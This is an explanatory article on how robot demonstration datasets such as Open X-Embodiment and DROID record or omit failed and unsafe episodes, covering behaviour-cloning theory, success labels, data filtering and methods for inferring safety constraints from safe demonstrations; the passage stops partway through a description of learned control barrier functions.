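# Failure and unsafe-action examples in large robot demonstration datasets

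## How robots learn from demonstrations, and what counts as a failure

A robot demonstration dataset is a collection of recordings of robots performing tasks, usually under a person's control. Laboratories use these datasets to train policies, the learned programs that turn a robot's sensor readings into its next action. The best-known open collections are Open X-Embodiment, which pools datasets from many laboratories, and DROID, which records a single arm design in many rooms. Most robot datasets are heavily skewed towards successful tasks, according to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, a survey of the field's data by Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026). A robot that works among people has to avoid spills and collisions as well as finish its tasks, and it isn't clear that it can learn to do so from recordings of completed tasks.

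### Recording and copying

Many of the recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, for example with hand controllers. The record of one attempt at a task is called an episode or a trajectory. It contains the camera images, the robot's state (such as its joint angles) and the commands the robot received, in time order. A demonstration is an episode recorded to show the robot what to do.

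Collecting demonstrations is slow because every hour takes a robot, an operator and someone to reset the scene. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, adds that operators often cannot feel what the gripper is touching and that, as he understands it, only a fraction of teleoperation data ends up being useful for training. Accidents also happen when an operator forgets that the robot is copying them and makes a sudden movement it can't handle. Ye and colleagues report that curators frequently discard failed, nearly failed and clumsy episodes, so many never reach a training set, and that others get only a coarse label.

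The standard way to learn from demonstrations is behaviour cloning. The policy receives the images and robot state from one moment in an episode and predicts the next action. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to reduce the difference between that prediction and what the operator did, then repeats the process with another moment.

Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup by the sink", and output robot actions. Developers usually start with a model that already relates images to text, then train it on robot episodes. Some VLAs, such as OpenVLA, predict each action one token at a time, as a language model predicts words. Others, such as π0.5, generate a continuous stretch of motion. Both kinds are trained mainly to reproduce the recorded actions, so they share the limits of cloning.

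### What the objective rewards

Written out, behaviour cloning picks the policy π that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σᵢ Σₜ log π(aₜⁱ | oₜⁱ)

Here oₜⁱ is what the robot observed at step t of episode i, aₜⁱ is the action the operator took there, and π(a | o) is the probability that the policy gives to action a after observing o. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that maximising the sum amounts to estimating how likely each whole episode is when the operator is in control. A perfect clone would therefore reproduce the operator's episodes, including any bad habits, as often as they occur under the operator. If the operator always carried the cup a finger's width from the kettle, the clone would too. The learner never sees a reward, and nothing in the set-up requires the operator to be skilled.

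Each term in the sum pairs a situation that somebody reached with the action that somebody took there. For example, one recorded moment might have three possible actions: the operator's move, a harmless detour, and a jab at the hand of a person standing by the counter. If the policy gives the operator's move a probability of 0.98, the term is log 0.98, about −0.02, whether the remaining 0.02 goes to the detour or to the jab. Training lowers the probability of both, because probabilities have to add up to one, but neither appears in the data, so the policy gets no signal that the jab is worse than the detour.

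Situations that no operator entered don't appear in the sum. Two policies that agree on every recorded moment get the same score, even if one stops when the cup starts to tip and the other speeds up. The objective doesn't constrain what a real network does in these unrecorded situations. Its behaviour there depends on how it generalises from recorded moments that look similar, and may be fine.

Plain cloning also can't learn from a bad example what to avoid. If someone adds episodes in which the robot knocks over a glass, the model is trained to reproduce that action too. Curators therefore have a decent reason to remove failures, and keeping them requires a change to the training, for instance labelling the episodes or scoring how well each action turned out.

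### Compounding error

A cloned policy will make small errors, and on a robot each error changes what the cameras see next. Suppose the gripper ends up a centimetre too low as it reaches for the cup. No operator ever had it there, so the policy now has to choose an action for a view that is missing from its data, and the next choice is likelier to be off as well. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result as

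J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²e

J(π) is the policy's expected total cost over T steps, and J(π*) is the expert's. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate e is the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action, averaged only over situations the expert encounters. The theorem holds for any cost on that scale, so it covers both missed grasps and collisions.

Suppose a policy copies the operator correctly on 99% of steps (e = 0.01) in a 100-step task (T = 100). If an error had no effect on later steps, we would expect 100 × 0.01 = 1 bad step. The bound allows 100² × 0.01 = 100 extra bad steps, which is every step of the task, so it guarantees nothing for this policy. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) caps the bound at the length of the task, min{T, eT²}, and both terms equal 100 here.

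A toy calculation shows where the extra mistakes come from. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of slipping at each step and never recovers, so every step after a slip is also bad. Over 100 steps, it has about a 37% chance of making no mistakes and averages about 37 bad steps. A formula that Ross and colleagues quote for a sequence-prediction problem, in which each prediction feeds into the next, gives about 29 mistakes at these values. Both figures are far above 1 but well below 100. Real tasks also tend to run longer than 100 steps. Ye and colleagues merged some 972,000 episodes, some of them simulated, totalling about 10,200 hours. That averages 38 seconds per episode, or nearly 400 steps for a robot that takes ten commands a second.

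The harm a mistake does depends largely on whether it can be undone. Ross and colleagues also prove a version of the guarantee in which uTe replaces T²e, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total error if the expert takes over immediately. The expert can correct a nudged cup in a step or two, and with u = 3, the example above gives 3 instead of 100. A dropped cup may be impossible to recover, which would make u much larger. This better guarantee requires a low error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, so someone has to show the policy what to do there. DAgger, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues propose, runs the policy, asks the expert for the right action in each situation it reaches, and adds the answers to the dataset.

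T²e is a worst-case bound, though, and it doesn't predict how a given robot will do. Foster and colleagues proved that the gap between the policy's performance and the expert's need only grow linearly with T when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the policy reuses one set of parameters at every step. If the total reward also stays within a fixed range, the gap need not grow with T at all, and their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game were consistent with this. But human operators vary in how they act, and Foster and colleagues also show that the number of demonstrations needed can then grow with the square of T again.

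Their proofs also assume that some available policy could match the expert exactly. That may not hold for human operators, who draw on memory, while most cloned policies see only the last frame or two (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*). Zeng and colleagues tested a common remedy for compounding error, in which the robot carries out several predicted actions before it looks again. With ten actions per look, 100 steps become 10 decisions, and a 1% error rate per decision would lower the bound to 1 out of a possible 10. They found that compounding error did matter, but that the mismatch in memory had a much stronger effect on the best number of actions per look, at least in their setting.

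According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the quadratic limit applies to problems with discrete states and actions. In continuous control, such as controlling a robot arm, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and changing the learning algorithm alone won't prevent this. The paper therefore examines how robots execute actions and how people collect the data.

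### Task failure and harm

A robot episode can go wrong in at least two ways. A task failure is an episode in which the robot did not do what it was asked to do. An unsafe event is a collision, a spill, excessive force or any other occurrence that harms or could harm people, property or the robot, whether or not the task succeeded. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The missed grasp alone does not show whether anything broke or what caused the miss, which might be an outdated position estimate, an unsuitable grip or a late movement.

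| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | The robot sets the cup by the sink and touches nothing else on the way. | The cup arrives by the sink, after the arm swept past a person's hand at speed. |
| Task failure | The gripper closes on air next to the cup, and the robot stops. | The robot drops the cup, which shatters at someone's feet. |

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) scores policies in simulation with the same four cells. The strongest of the four policies in its main comparison finished 42% of episodes as safe successes, 6% as unsafe successes, 37% as safe failures and 15% as unsafe failures. The weakest finished 20% as safe successes, 12% as unsafe successes, 31% as safe failures and 37% as unsafe failures. Most of the strongest policy's failures therefore broke no safety limit, and more than a third of the weakest policy's successes broke at least one.

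Filtering a dataset by task outcome keeps every successful episode, even those where the arm sweeps past a person's hand. It also discards episodes where the robot misses and then stops, which is about the best thing a robot in trouble can do. Keeping the failures doesn't by itself show which ones were unsafe. DROID, for example, includes about 16,000 episodes marked unsuccessful, but the mark does not record whether the arm hit or spilled anything.

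Counting unsafe actions also requires setting safety limits. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets them at 200 newtons of contact force, 5 millimetres of movement for objects the robot should not move, and 15 degrees of tilt for objects being carried. It drops the tilt limit for tasks that require tilting, such as putting a bottle in a wine rack. Totals depend heavily on these limits and on the tasks, so they mean little without knowing the rules used. One in eight successes was unsafe for Lyu and colleagues' strongest policy, compared with 71% of successes across the policies in *SafeStage* (2026).

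A near miss is a situation that came close to an unsafe event without becoming one. If nothing worse happens, the episode goes in the table's safe column, along with episodes in which the robot kept well clear of hazards. Lyu and colleagues keep near misses visible by giving each hazard a running score, such as the gap between the arm and an obstacle minus the smallest gap allowed. A score below zero is a violation, and a small positive score is a warning. They call it a lucky success when a robot completes a task with a score that stays just above zero throughout. In one of their episodes, a robot lifted a pot while spending about 40% of the time in the warning zone around a heat source, without crossing the limit. The episode still counted as an unsafe success because the robot crossed a limit on its clearance from other things.

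The table counts the arm that swept past a person's hand as an unsafe event, even though it touched nobody, because an arm moving that fast and that close could have hurt someone. If it had passed slowly, just outside the permitted distance, it would have been a near miss.

A recovery is the set of actions that bring a robot back from a bad state to one from which the task can go on. It happens within an episode, so labels that classify whole episodes by success and safety don't record it. A robot that misses the cup, opens its gripper and tries again finishes as a safe success. If a robot knocks a glass to the floor, breaking it, and then delivers the cup, it has recovered the task, but the episode is still unsafe. Recoveries are valuable for training a cloned policy because they show the right action in states a flawless demonstrator would never reach. A plain success label doesn't distinguish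 these episodes from ones where nothing went wrong. Ye and colleagues want future datasets to note when a failure began, what caused it, what the robot did to recover and how things ended.

This raises two questions for anyone who trains robots on such data. How much can a policy learn about avoiding harm from good outcomes alone, for instance by inferring that actions careful demonstrators never take are forbidden? And how much does it help to add bad outcomes deliberately, given that real crashes and failed attempts use up time and equipment?

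## What Open X-Embodiment and DROID contain

Open X-Embodiment combines recordings that laboratories had already made for their own research, whereas DROID consists of new recordings made under one procedure. The two datasets therefore differ in how failures came to be included or left out.

### Sixty datasets in one format

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories and converted them to a single file format. The result has more than a million episodes from 22 kinds of robot, ranging from single arms to two-armed and four-legged machines. Most of the recorded skills involve picking things up and putting them down, but there are many less common ones, such as wiping and assembling.

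O'Neill and colleagues used a shared action format to train one policy on data from many arms. Each action is seven numbers, which cover the gripper's position, its rotation and how far it opens. The numbers are positions in some datasets and speeds in others, and they are measured along different directions, so the same seven numbers can produce very different motions. As a result, nobody can tell from the numbers alone which commands are dangerous. A rule against fast movements, for example, would need a separate limit for each dataset.

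The collection has kept growing, so its reported size varies by source and date. *Octo* (Ghosh, Walke and colleagues, 2024) puts it at about 1.5 million episodes, and *Re-Mix* (Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues, 2024) puts it at more than 2 million. Open X-Embodiment now includes DROID, so adding the two datasets' totals would count some episodes twice.

Some episodes in Open X-Embodiment come from scripts, which are fixed programs of movements, rather than from human operators. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) reports that scripts produced all 162,000 episodes in RoboNet, 70% of the 98,500 in RoboSet and 15% of the 60,100 in BridgeData V2. Open X-Embodiment includes all three datasets. A script continues whether or not a grasp worked, so scripted episodes probably contain more missed grasps than teleoperated ones, but the comparison in *DROID* doesn't include failure rates.

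### The Kuka grasping episodes

The clearest exception to the pattern of curated successes is a set of recordings of Kuka robot arms picking objects out of bins. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 580,392 episodes, which come from QT-Opt, a 2018 reinforcement learning project. In reinforcement learning, a robot tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow, so it needs missed grasps as well as good ones. Ghosh and colleagues list QT-Opt among the projects that collected data autonomously. Each episode has a true-or-false success field and each step has a reward, but the catalogue doesn't give the number of successes.

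If Open X-Embodiment holds 1.5 million episodes, the Kuka set makes up about 39% of it. That share is rough because O'Neill and colleagues name the xArm and Google robots as the largest sources of episodes, which suggests that they counted the Kuka data differently. Even so, the million-plus episodes in the downloadable collection are not all successful demonstrations.

Whether a policy trains on the missed grasps depends on the code that prepares the data. Pertsch (2023), in *RLDS Dataset Modification*, published a script that downloads 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment and shrinks their images. According to a comment in the code, these are the datasets used for OpenVLA. The script keeps a Kuka episode only if its success field is true, but it doesn't apply this filter to the other 26 datasets, which include DROID.

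The case of RT-X, the family of policies that O'Neill and colleagues trained, is less clear. They used only 12 datasets, including the Kuka one, because those were all the data they had at the time of the experiments. They probably also left out some episodes, since Ghosh and colleagues put the RT-X training data at 350,000 episodes, which is fewer than the Kuka set has on its own. If the two counts are comparable, RT-X was trained without at least 230,000 of the Kuka episodes. These could plausibly be the failures, but O'Neill and colleagues' description of the training data doesn't settle it.

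Ghosh and colleagues selected whole datasets to train Octo, an open policy trained on 800,000 episodes. They removed datasets that had no images, used the wrong kind of control signal, or were too repetitive, blurry or niche, then doubled the weight of the more diverse ones. They don't mention filtering by outcome. The Kuka set makes up 17% of the average training batch, and if they left its missed grasps in, Octo was trained to copy them.

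That may do less damage than it sounds, because Octo receives its task either as a written instruction or as a picture of the goal. During training, Ghosh and colleagues take that picture from a later moment in the same episode, a technique called hindsight goal relabelling. Suppose the gripper closes on air beside a block. The episode is a bad example of "pick up the block", but when paired with one of its own later frames, it is a good example of how to reach a scene where the gripper is shut and the block is still on the table.

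This makes failed episodes usable for behaviour cloning, but it does not account for harm. An episode that ends with a broken glass would become a correct demonstration of how to break a glass. The policy would learn what the actions lead to, which is useful, but nothing in training would mark that result as one to avoid.

The pooled data also seem to contain some recoveries. Ghosh and colleagues tried two ways of encoding the gripper commands and found that with one of them the policy retried less after a failed grasp, which made it worse overall. The policy could have learned to retry from the Kuka robots, or from human operators who fumbled and tried again.

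### How operators recorded DROID

Khazatsky and colleagues had 50 people at 13 institutions record DROID over 12 months, in 564 scenes across North America, Asia and Europe. They used 18 copies of the same set-up, which has a Franka Panda arm with a two-fingered gripper, mounted on a wheeled desk, two cameras beside the workspace and a third on the robot's wrist. The operator steers the arm with the hand controllers of a virtual-reality headset, and the system records the robot's state and commands 15 times a second.

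A collector starts each session by moving the robot to a new place, such as another corner of a kitchen. The collector then positions the cameras and enters every task that the scene allows, either from a list or by typing. The software picks one of these tasks at random for each episode, so that collectors don't favour easy tasks or nearby objects. It also occasionally prompts them to change something, such as the lighting or the objects in the scene. A collector typically records up to 100 episodes, or about 20 minutes of data, before moving on. Afterwards, crowd workers watch the recordings and write up to three instructions per episode.

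This gives DROID excellent coverage of places and objects. Its coverage of outcomes is narrower, first because operators avoid accidents. An operator who sees a glass near the edge of the counter will steer around it. Khazatsky and colleagues wanted their procedure to prevent errors in recording, encourage diverse data and let collectors choose scenes and tasks creatively. These goals are sensible, but none gives a collector a reason to record what happens when the arm hits the glass.

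The procedure aimed to prevent recording mistakes, including the operator appearing in the camera view. That is reasonable, since the operator won't be there when the policy runs, but it also removes the most obvious source of footage of a robot arm working close to a person. People presumably appear in some recordings, because the team blurred faces before releasing the data. But a policy trained on DROID probably gets few examples of how an arm should move when someone reaches across the table.

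### Episodes marked "not successful"

At the end of each DROID episode, the collector marks whether it was a success. Khazatsky and colleagues report 76,000 successful episodes and roughly 16,000 marked "not successful". The release includes both, but the dataset's stated size counts only the successful ones. About 17% of the released episodes are therefore failures. Someone who knows only the stated size could assume that DROID contains no failures and train on thousands of them without checking the marks.

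NVIDIA published its own conversion of DROID in April 2026. The Hugging Face page for this version lists separate totals for successes and failures. The durations below are calculated from the page's frame counts at 15 frames a second.

| | Successful | Not successful |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes, according to Khazatsky and colleagues | 76,000 | about 16,000 |
| Episodes in NVIDIA's conversion | 57,639 | 14,268 |
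| Total duration in NVIDIA's conversion | 346 hours | 69 hours |
| Average episode in NVIDIA's conversion | 21.6 seconds | 17.4 seconds |
| Task IDs in NVIDIA's conversion | 53,086 | 52 |

NVIDIA's total is 22% lower than the one from Khazatsky and colleagues. NVIDIA converted the raw recordings, and the DROID website once warned that the team had missed 20% of the episodes when copying the raw data to the public store. The team expected to fix this within days. An incomplete copy would explain most of the gap, but that is a guess. Hugging Face's page notes the difference without explaining it.

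The more striking difference is in the last row. In this file format, each distinct task description normally gets its own ID. The successful episodes have nearly one ID each, as we would expect if crowd workers described every episode in their own words. The failures share 52 IDs, an average of 274 episodes per ID.

This could mean that nearly all the failures have a blank description, or that they kept only a general label, such as an option the collector picked from the software's task list. The table of IDs doesn't show which, but either way the failures can't have many individual descriptions. openpi's *Training on DROID*, a guide to training with the open-source code of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, puts the number of episodes with written instructions at about 75,000, close to the number of successes. So probably few or none of the failures have detailed instructions,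 though neither source confirms this.

The missing instructions matter because an episode only fails relative to some task. If the robot moves a spoon from the bowl to the table, that is a success for "take the spoon out" and a failure for "stir the soup". Without the instruction, a person watching the recording may be able to guess what the operator was trying to do, but a VLA trained on pairs of instructions and actions has no instruction to pair with the robot's actions.

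The failures are still useful for models that don't need instructions. NVIDIA's intended uses for its conversion include models that predict what follows an action, and for these, a demonstration in which a spoon slips out of the gripper is as informative as a successful one.

### The case for filtering

The openpi guide reports that filtering DROID significantly improves policies, although it gives no figures. The filter removes idle stretches in which the robot doesn't move, which are partly a result of the virtual-reality controls. A policy trained to imitate the demonstrations learns to copy these pauses. Most policies trained on DROID predict a sequence of actions, carry out the first eight, and then predict again from a new camera image. If all eight actions keep the robot still, the new image is almost the same as the last one, so the policy may keep predicting no movement indefinitely.

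openpi's *make new droid idle filter default* (2025) sets out the rule. The filter keeps stretches of an episode that contain at most seven idle frames in a row, so that at least one of any eight actions involves movement. It also discards moving stretches shorter than 16 frames, or about a second. Before this change, the code applied no idle filter unless the user supplied one.

The filter may make policies less safe. Seven frames at 15 frames a second is about half a second, so the training data rarely includes the robot standing still for longer than that. Most pauses in DROID are probably operators getting their bearings, but the filter would also remove a pause made because someone had leaned into the workspace, since it checks only whether the robot moved. Stopping is often the right thing for a robot to do near a person, and a policy is unlikely to learn it from data with the pauses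 removed.

The guide's discussion of filtering covers idle time but doesn't make clear whether failed episodes are kept. They would be easy to remove. The guide's example path to the raw data includes a folder named "success", and the training version of DROID stores each episode's original file path, so a trainer could filter on the folder name. Requiring a written instruction would probably remove most of them too, since few failures seem to have one.

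Developers also filter data when they decide how much weight to give each dataset. Hejna and colleagues point out that experts chose the mixtures for RT-X, Octo and OpenVLA by intuition, and that for Octo and OpenVLA they relied on a subjective sense of which datasets were interesting. Their method, Re-Mix, sets the weights automatically. It trains a reference policy on all the data, then trains a second policy and measures how much worse the second is at predicting the recorded actions in each dataset. Datasets with a large gap get more weight because the second policy can still learn from them. Datasets whose actions both policies predict poorly get less weight, and low-quality recorded actions can be one cause.

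Policies trained with the Re-Mix weights performed 38% better on average than policies trained with uniform weights, and 32% better than those trained with the human-chosen RT-X weights. Re-Mix also selected a quarter of the data that worked nearly as well for training as the full dataset. Hejna and colleagues conclude that curation can have an outsized effect on performance, which helps explain why developers are so willing to discard data.

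But the measure is how well a policy can copy the actions, and it can easily go wrong. Hejna and colleagues replaced the actions in part of a dataset with random noise. With a common way of scaling the actions, the method gave 94% of the weight to the noise. After they changed the scaling, that fell to 16%. Even when the method works properly, it has no information about what happened in the room. If an operator bumped the same cupboard door in the same way every time, the bump would be easy to predict and would look like good data.

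### What a success mark leaves out

DROID's success mark doesn't record harm or near misses. It also doesn't show why an attempt failed or which frames went wrong, and failures in NVIDIA's conversion average 261 frames. An attempt where the object slipped gets the same mark as one where the task was impossible for the gripper.

The DROID website lists the fields in the version it recommends for training, which include camera images, positions, commands, instructions and a reward that is 1 on the last step of a demonstration. No field records collisions, spills or the cause of a failure. The Kuka set has a reward at every step, but it also has no fields for contact force or damage. To count unsafe events in either collection, someone would have to watch the videos or infer the events from the sensor readings.

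DROID may already contain some of the evidence. NVIDIA's conversion includes the measured torque, or turning force, at each of the arm's seven joints. When the arm pushes against something, the torques rise above what its own weight and movement require. In principle, a program could search all 72,000 episodes for hard contacts and give a person a list to check. At 15 readings a second, the search could miss a knock shorter than 67 milliseconds. It could also flag harmless actions such as pushing a drawer shut, because that also raises the torque. It wouldn't find spills or near misses, which involve little or no force on the arm.

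A policy trained on the recommended version can't use these torque readings, because the listed fields don't include them. The positions and commands might give some indication of contact, for instance when the arm stops short of where the operator told it to go. Otherwise the policy has to judge contact from three camera views of 320 by 180 pixels.

### What 76,000 clean episodes would show

Suppose that someone did watch all 76,000 successful DROID episodes and found no unsafe events. That would be good evidence that such events are rare, and it is possible to work out how rare. If each episode has a probability p of containing an unsafe event, the probability that n episodes in a row contain none is

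(1 − p)ⁿ

The largest p still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this probability 5%. For large n, that p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 76,000, it gives about 1 in 25,000, and we could then say with 95% confidence that the rate was lower than that.

DROID's 76,000 episodes add up to 350 hours, so by the same rule the limit is about one unsafe event in 117 hours of operation. A robot that worked eight hours a day could cause one every two weeks and still be consistent with the clean record. Whether that's acceptable depends on the event. A scratched table every two weeks is a nuisance, but most households wouldn't accept a burned hand that often.

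The rule also assumes that episodes are independent, but DROID's are not, because one person records up to 100 of them in the same scene, with the same furniture and habits. If hazards mostly depend on the scene, then 564 scenes is a better sample size than 76,000 episodes, and the limit is only about 1 scene in 188. The right sample size is probably between the two.

The search above also skipped the 16,000 failures, which is probably where an episode went if the operator knocked something over and gave up. Any estimate of how often DROID's operators caused harm should start with those episodes.

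The largest problem is that the rate describes the 50 operators who steered the robot, whereas a policy trained on their data makes its own mistakes. The policy might be gentler than the operators, for instance if it moves more slowly, but the clean record is almost no evidence for or against this.

To support the same claim about a policy, someone would need to run it 76,000 times without an unsafe event, and would probably have to start again after retraining it. O'Neill and colleagues ran 3,600 trials on six robots for all their RT-X experiments. Even if none of those trials had an unsafe event, the rule of three would only put the rate below 1 in 1,200, averaged over several policies.

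## Inferring forbidden actions from safe demonstrations alone

Some clean episodes are much more informative than others, and a count of episodes doesn't reflect this. Suppose an operator moves a full cup from the counter to the sink, and an open laptop lies on the direct route. If the operator steers around the laptop every time, the task alone doesn't explain the extra time and effort. A rule against carrying drinks over laptops would explain it, and a learner that knew the task could infer that rule without seeing a spill. This is probably the best argument that safe demonstrations are enough, and several research groups have built algorithms based on it.

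### What a detour is worth as evidence

Give the direct route a cost of 4 and the detour a cost of 6. People don't always choose the cheapest option, so a common model has them pick each route with a probability proportional to exp(−cost). If the space above the laptop is allowed, the probability that the operator takes the detour is

e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.119

If that space is forbidden, the detour is the only route left, so its probability is 1. One detour is therefore about 8.4 times as likely with the rule as without it, and ten independent detours are 8.4¹⁰, or about 1.7 billion, times as likely. Someone who initially gave the rule a one-in-a-million chance should then favour it by about 1,700 to one.

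The result depends on the laptop being in the way. If it sits at the far end of the counter, so that a route over it costs 24, the operator will almost certainly take the direct route whether or not a rule exists. The ratio in favour of the rule is then almost exactly 1 after ten direct trips and only about 1.0002 after 76,000. The operator may care just as much about the laptop, but the recordings contain almost no evidence of it.

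### Finding the most likely rules

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this calculation to many routes and many possible rules. They start with a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each and where those actions lead. The model includes the demonstrator's reward, which is minus the cost in the cup example, but not the rules. If C is a set of forbidden actions and states, the probability of a path ξ that obeys C is

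P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)

Here R(ξ) is the path's total reward, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over every path that C permits. A path that breaks a rule has probability 0. Multiplying the probabilities of N demonstrations puts Z(C)ᴺ in the denominator.

The numerator is the same for every set of rules C that the demonstrators obeyed, because their paths and rewards are fixed. The denominator shrinks as C forbids more. The most likely rules therefore forbid the paths we would most have expected, without forbidding any path a demonstrator took. In the cup example, one rule removes 88% of the expected behaviour.

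Forbidding actions that don't appear in the demonstrations never lowers the likelihood of those demonstrations. If the constraint set C can be any set, the most likely answer is therefore to forbid everything that nobody did, as Scobee and Sastry point out. A robot with those rules couldn't pass a centimetre to the left of a recorded path. According to *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023), the problem is ill-posed by definition, since many sets of constraints fit the same demonstrations. The learner needs an extra assumption about what rules look like to distinguish forbidden actions from those that were never demonstrated.

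One way to limit the inferred rules is to choose them from a list of plausible ones. Another is to subtract a penalty for each additional rule, as in the objective given in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds rules one at a time, each forbidding a single state, action or feature, such as "over electronics". It picks the rule that removes the most remaining probability, recalculates, and stops when the next rule would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold. They prove that i rules chosen this way remove at least 1 − ((i−1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best i rules could remove, which is 75% for two rules and never less than 63%. This guarantee covers only how much probability the rules remove, so the rules can still be wrong.

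In the first test, simulated agents crossed a 9-by-9 grid with several hidden rules. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found rules that matched the true ones but missed others, including a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so agents had almost no reason to make that move. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learned rules fitted the data closely, but many were false.

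The second test used 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly forbade three others. Scobee and Sastry estimated people's walking preferences from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle. Robot datasets rarely include such a comparison, because teams don't usually record a kitchen task again with the hazard removed. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) extended the method to continuous motion by approximating the motion with a grid, and tested it on a simple pendulum model.

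### Proving that a region is unsafe

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume that each demonstration is safe and that its cost is close to the lowest possible for a safe path. Any path between the same two points that the robot could physically follow at a much lower cost must then break some unknown rule, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. The algorithm must be given the cost function and a model of how the robot moves.

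The method divides the space into cells and generates many paths that would be more efficient than the demonstrated ones. Every cell on a demonstrated path must be safe, and every more efficient path must contain at least one unsafe cell. In the cup example, the direct route might cross five cells. If other demonstrations pass through four of them, the fifth must be unsafe. A solver looks for ways to label the cells that satisfy both rules, and a cell is proven unsafe if none of them marks it as safe.

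Chou and colleagues tried this on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped unsafe region, where there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, ways to choose the unsafe cells. Four demonstrations never entered eight of the cells, so the safe paths alone left 2⁸, or 256, possibilities. Adding the more efficient paths left three. The same six of the eight unvisited cells are unsafe in all three possibilities, and so is at least one of the other two. No task on the grid could distinguish among the three. The algorithm can prove a cell safe only if a demonstrator visited it.

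They also prove a limit on what anyone can learn this way. The algorithm can prove that a point is unsafe only if every other point on the lower-cost path is known to be safe. The unsafe point must therefore be within one time step of a safe one, so the algorithm can only prove that an outer shell of the region is unsafe. For an arm that moves at half a metre per second and receives 15 commands a second, the shell is about 3 centimetres thick. A complete shell would be enough to keep a robot out, but it usually has gaps. If the cost is path length, for example, no shortcut enters the region at just one point along a long straight edge, so the algorithm can't prove anything about those edges.

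A single simulated demonstration on hilly ground was enough for the algorithm to recover the exact slope limit that the robot had to obey, since it already had the slope at each point as a feature. Human demonstrations were harder to learn from. When people steered a simulated car around a box, the algorithm treated any path with less than 90% of the human path's cost as certainly unsafe, and the probability fell to zero as the cost approached that of the human path. The error was the highest in any of the experiments, as the researchers expected, because this rule can mislabel some paths.

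### When the goals are unknown

Both methods require knowing what the demonstrator was trying to minimise. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, drop this requirement. They assume that demonstrators have different goals but obey the same rules, and that each rule caps the average total of some cost, such as time spent too close to another car. They also assume that each cost is a weighted sum of known features.

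If two ways of behaving both stay under the caps, choosing between them at random also does, because the average of two numbers below a cap is below it too. Any behaviour whose feature totals fall between those of the demonstrations is therefore safe, even if the demonstrators were inefficient. Mathematically, the safe set is the convex hull of the demonstrations' feature totals.

For example, one operator might carry cups at an average of 0.2 metres per second with a 10-degree tilt, while another carries them at 0.6 metres per second with a 2-degree tilt. The method certifies a behaviour halfway between them, at 0.4 metres per second and 6 degrees, as safe. It doesn't certify one that combines the higher speed with the larger tilt. It also doesn't certify moving at 0.1 metres per second with a 1-degree tilt, though most of us would call that gentler, because it doesn't assume that slower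 or more level movement is safer.

Lindner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, this is the largest set of behaviours that can be guaranteed safe. For any behaviour outside it, there are goals and rules under which every demonstration is optimal and that behaviour is a violation, so no one can tell from the demonstrations alone whether it is forbidden or merely untried.

In a driving simulator, the method learned rules from cars turning left and right at an intersection, and cars that then drove straight on obeyed those rules. It needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. With too few, the optimiser sometimes found no acceptable way to drive, and the car waited before the intersection instead. The comparison method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from the demonstrations and has no separate rules. Its cars usually avoided crashes but broke limits on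 speed and distance, especially when the task changed.

The simulator's features included whether the car had crashed or left the street, so a person had already specified which events matter. *One-Class Decision Trees* also reports that the convex hull was unsuitable for the environments tested. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) gives conditions under which learned constraints stay valid on new tasks, but its analysis ignores errors from having a limited number of demonstrations.

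### Where "unsafe" points come from

Knowing which states are harmful isn't enough for a moving robot, because it may be unable to stop in time. An arm that is 5 centimetres from a glass and moving fast hasn't touched anything yet, but the collision may already be unavoidable. A control barrier function handles this by giving each state x a number h(x) that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. In every state, some available command must satisfy

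dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge the right-hand side is zero, so h can't fall at all. A robot that starts inside and always uses such commands stays inside. A filter can check each command from a policy and, if necessary, replace it with the closest one that meets the condition.

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, train h on expert recordings. Training also needs points where h is negative, but the experts never visited any unsafe states. Robey and colleagues therefore make these points themselves:

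1. They draw a small ball around every state that the experts visited and treat the combined region as known territory.
2. They wrap a thin layer around the territory and fill it with closely spaced points, which they label unsafe.
3. They train h to be positive on the experts' states and negative on the layer, and to meet the condition above for the commands that the experts gave.

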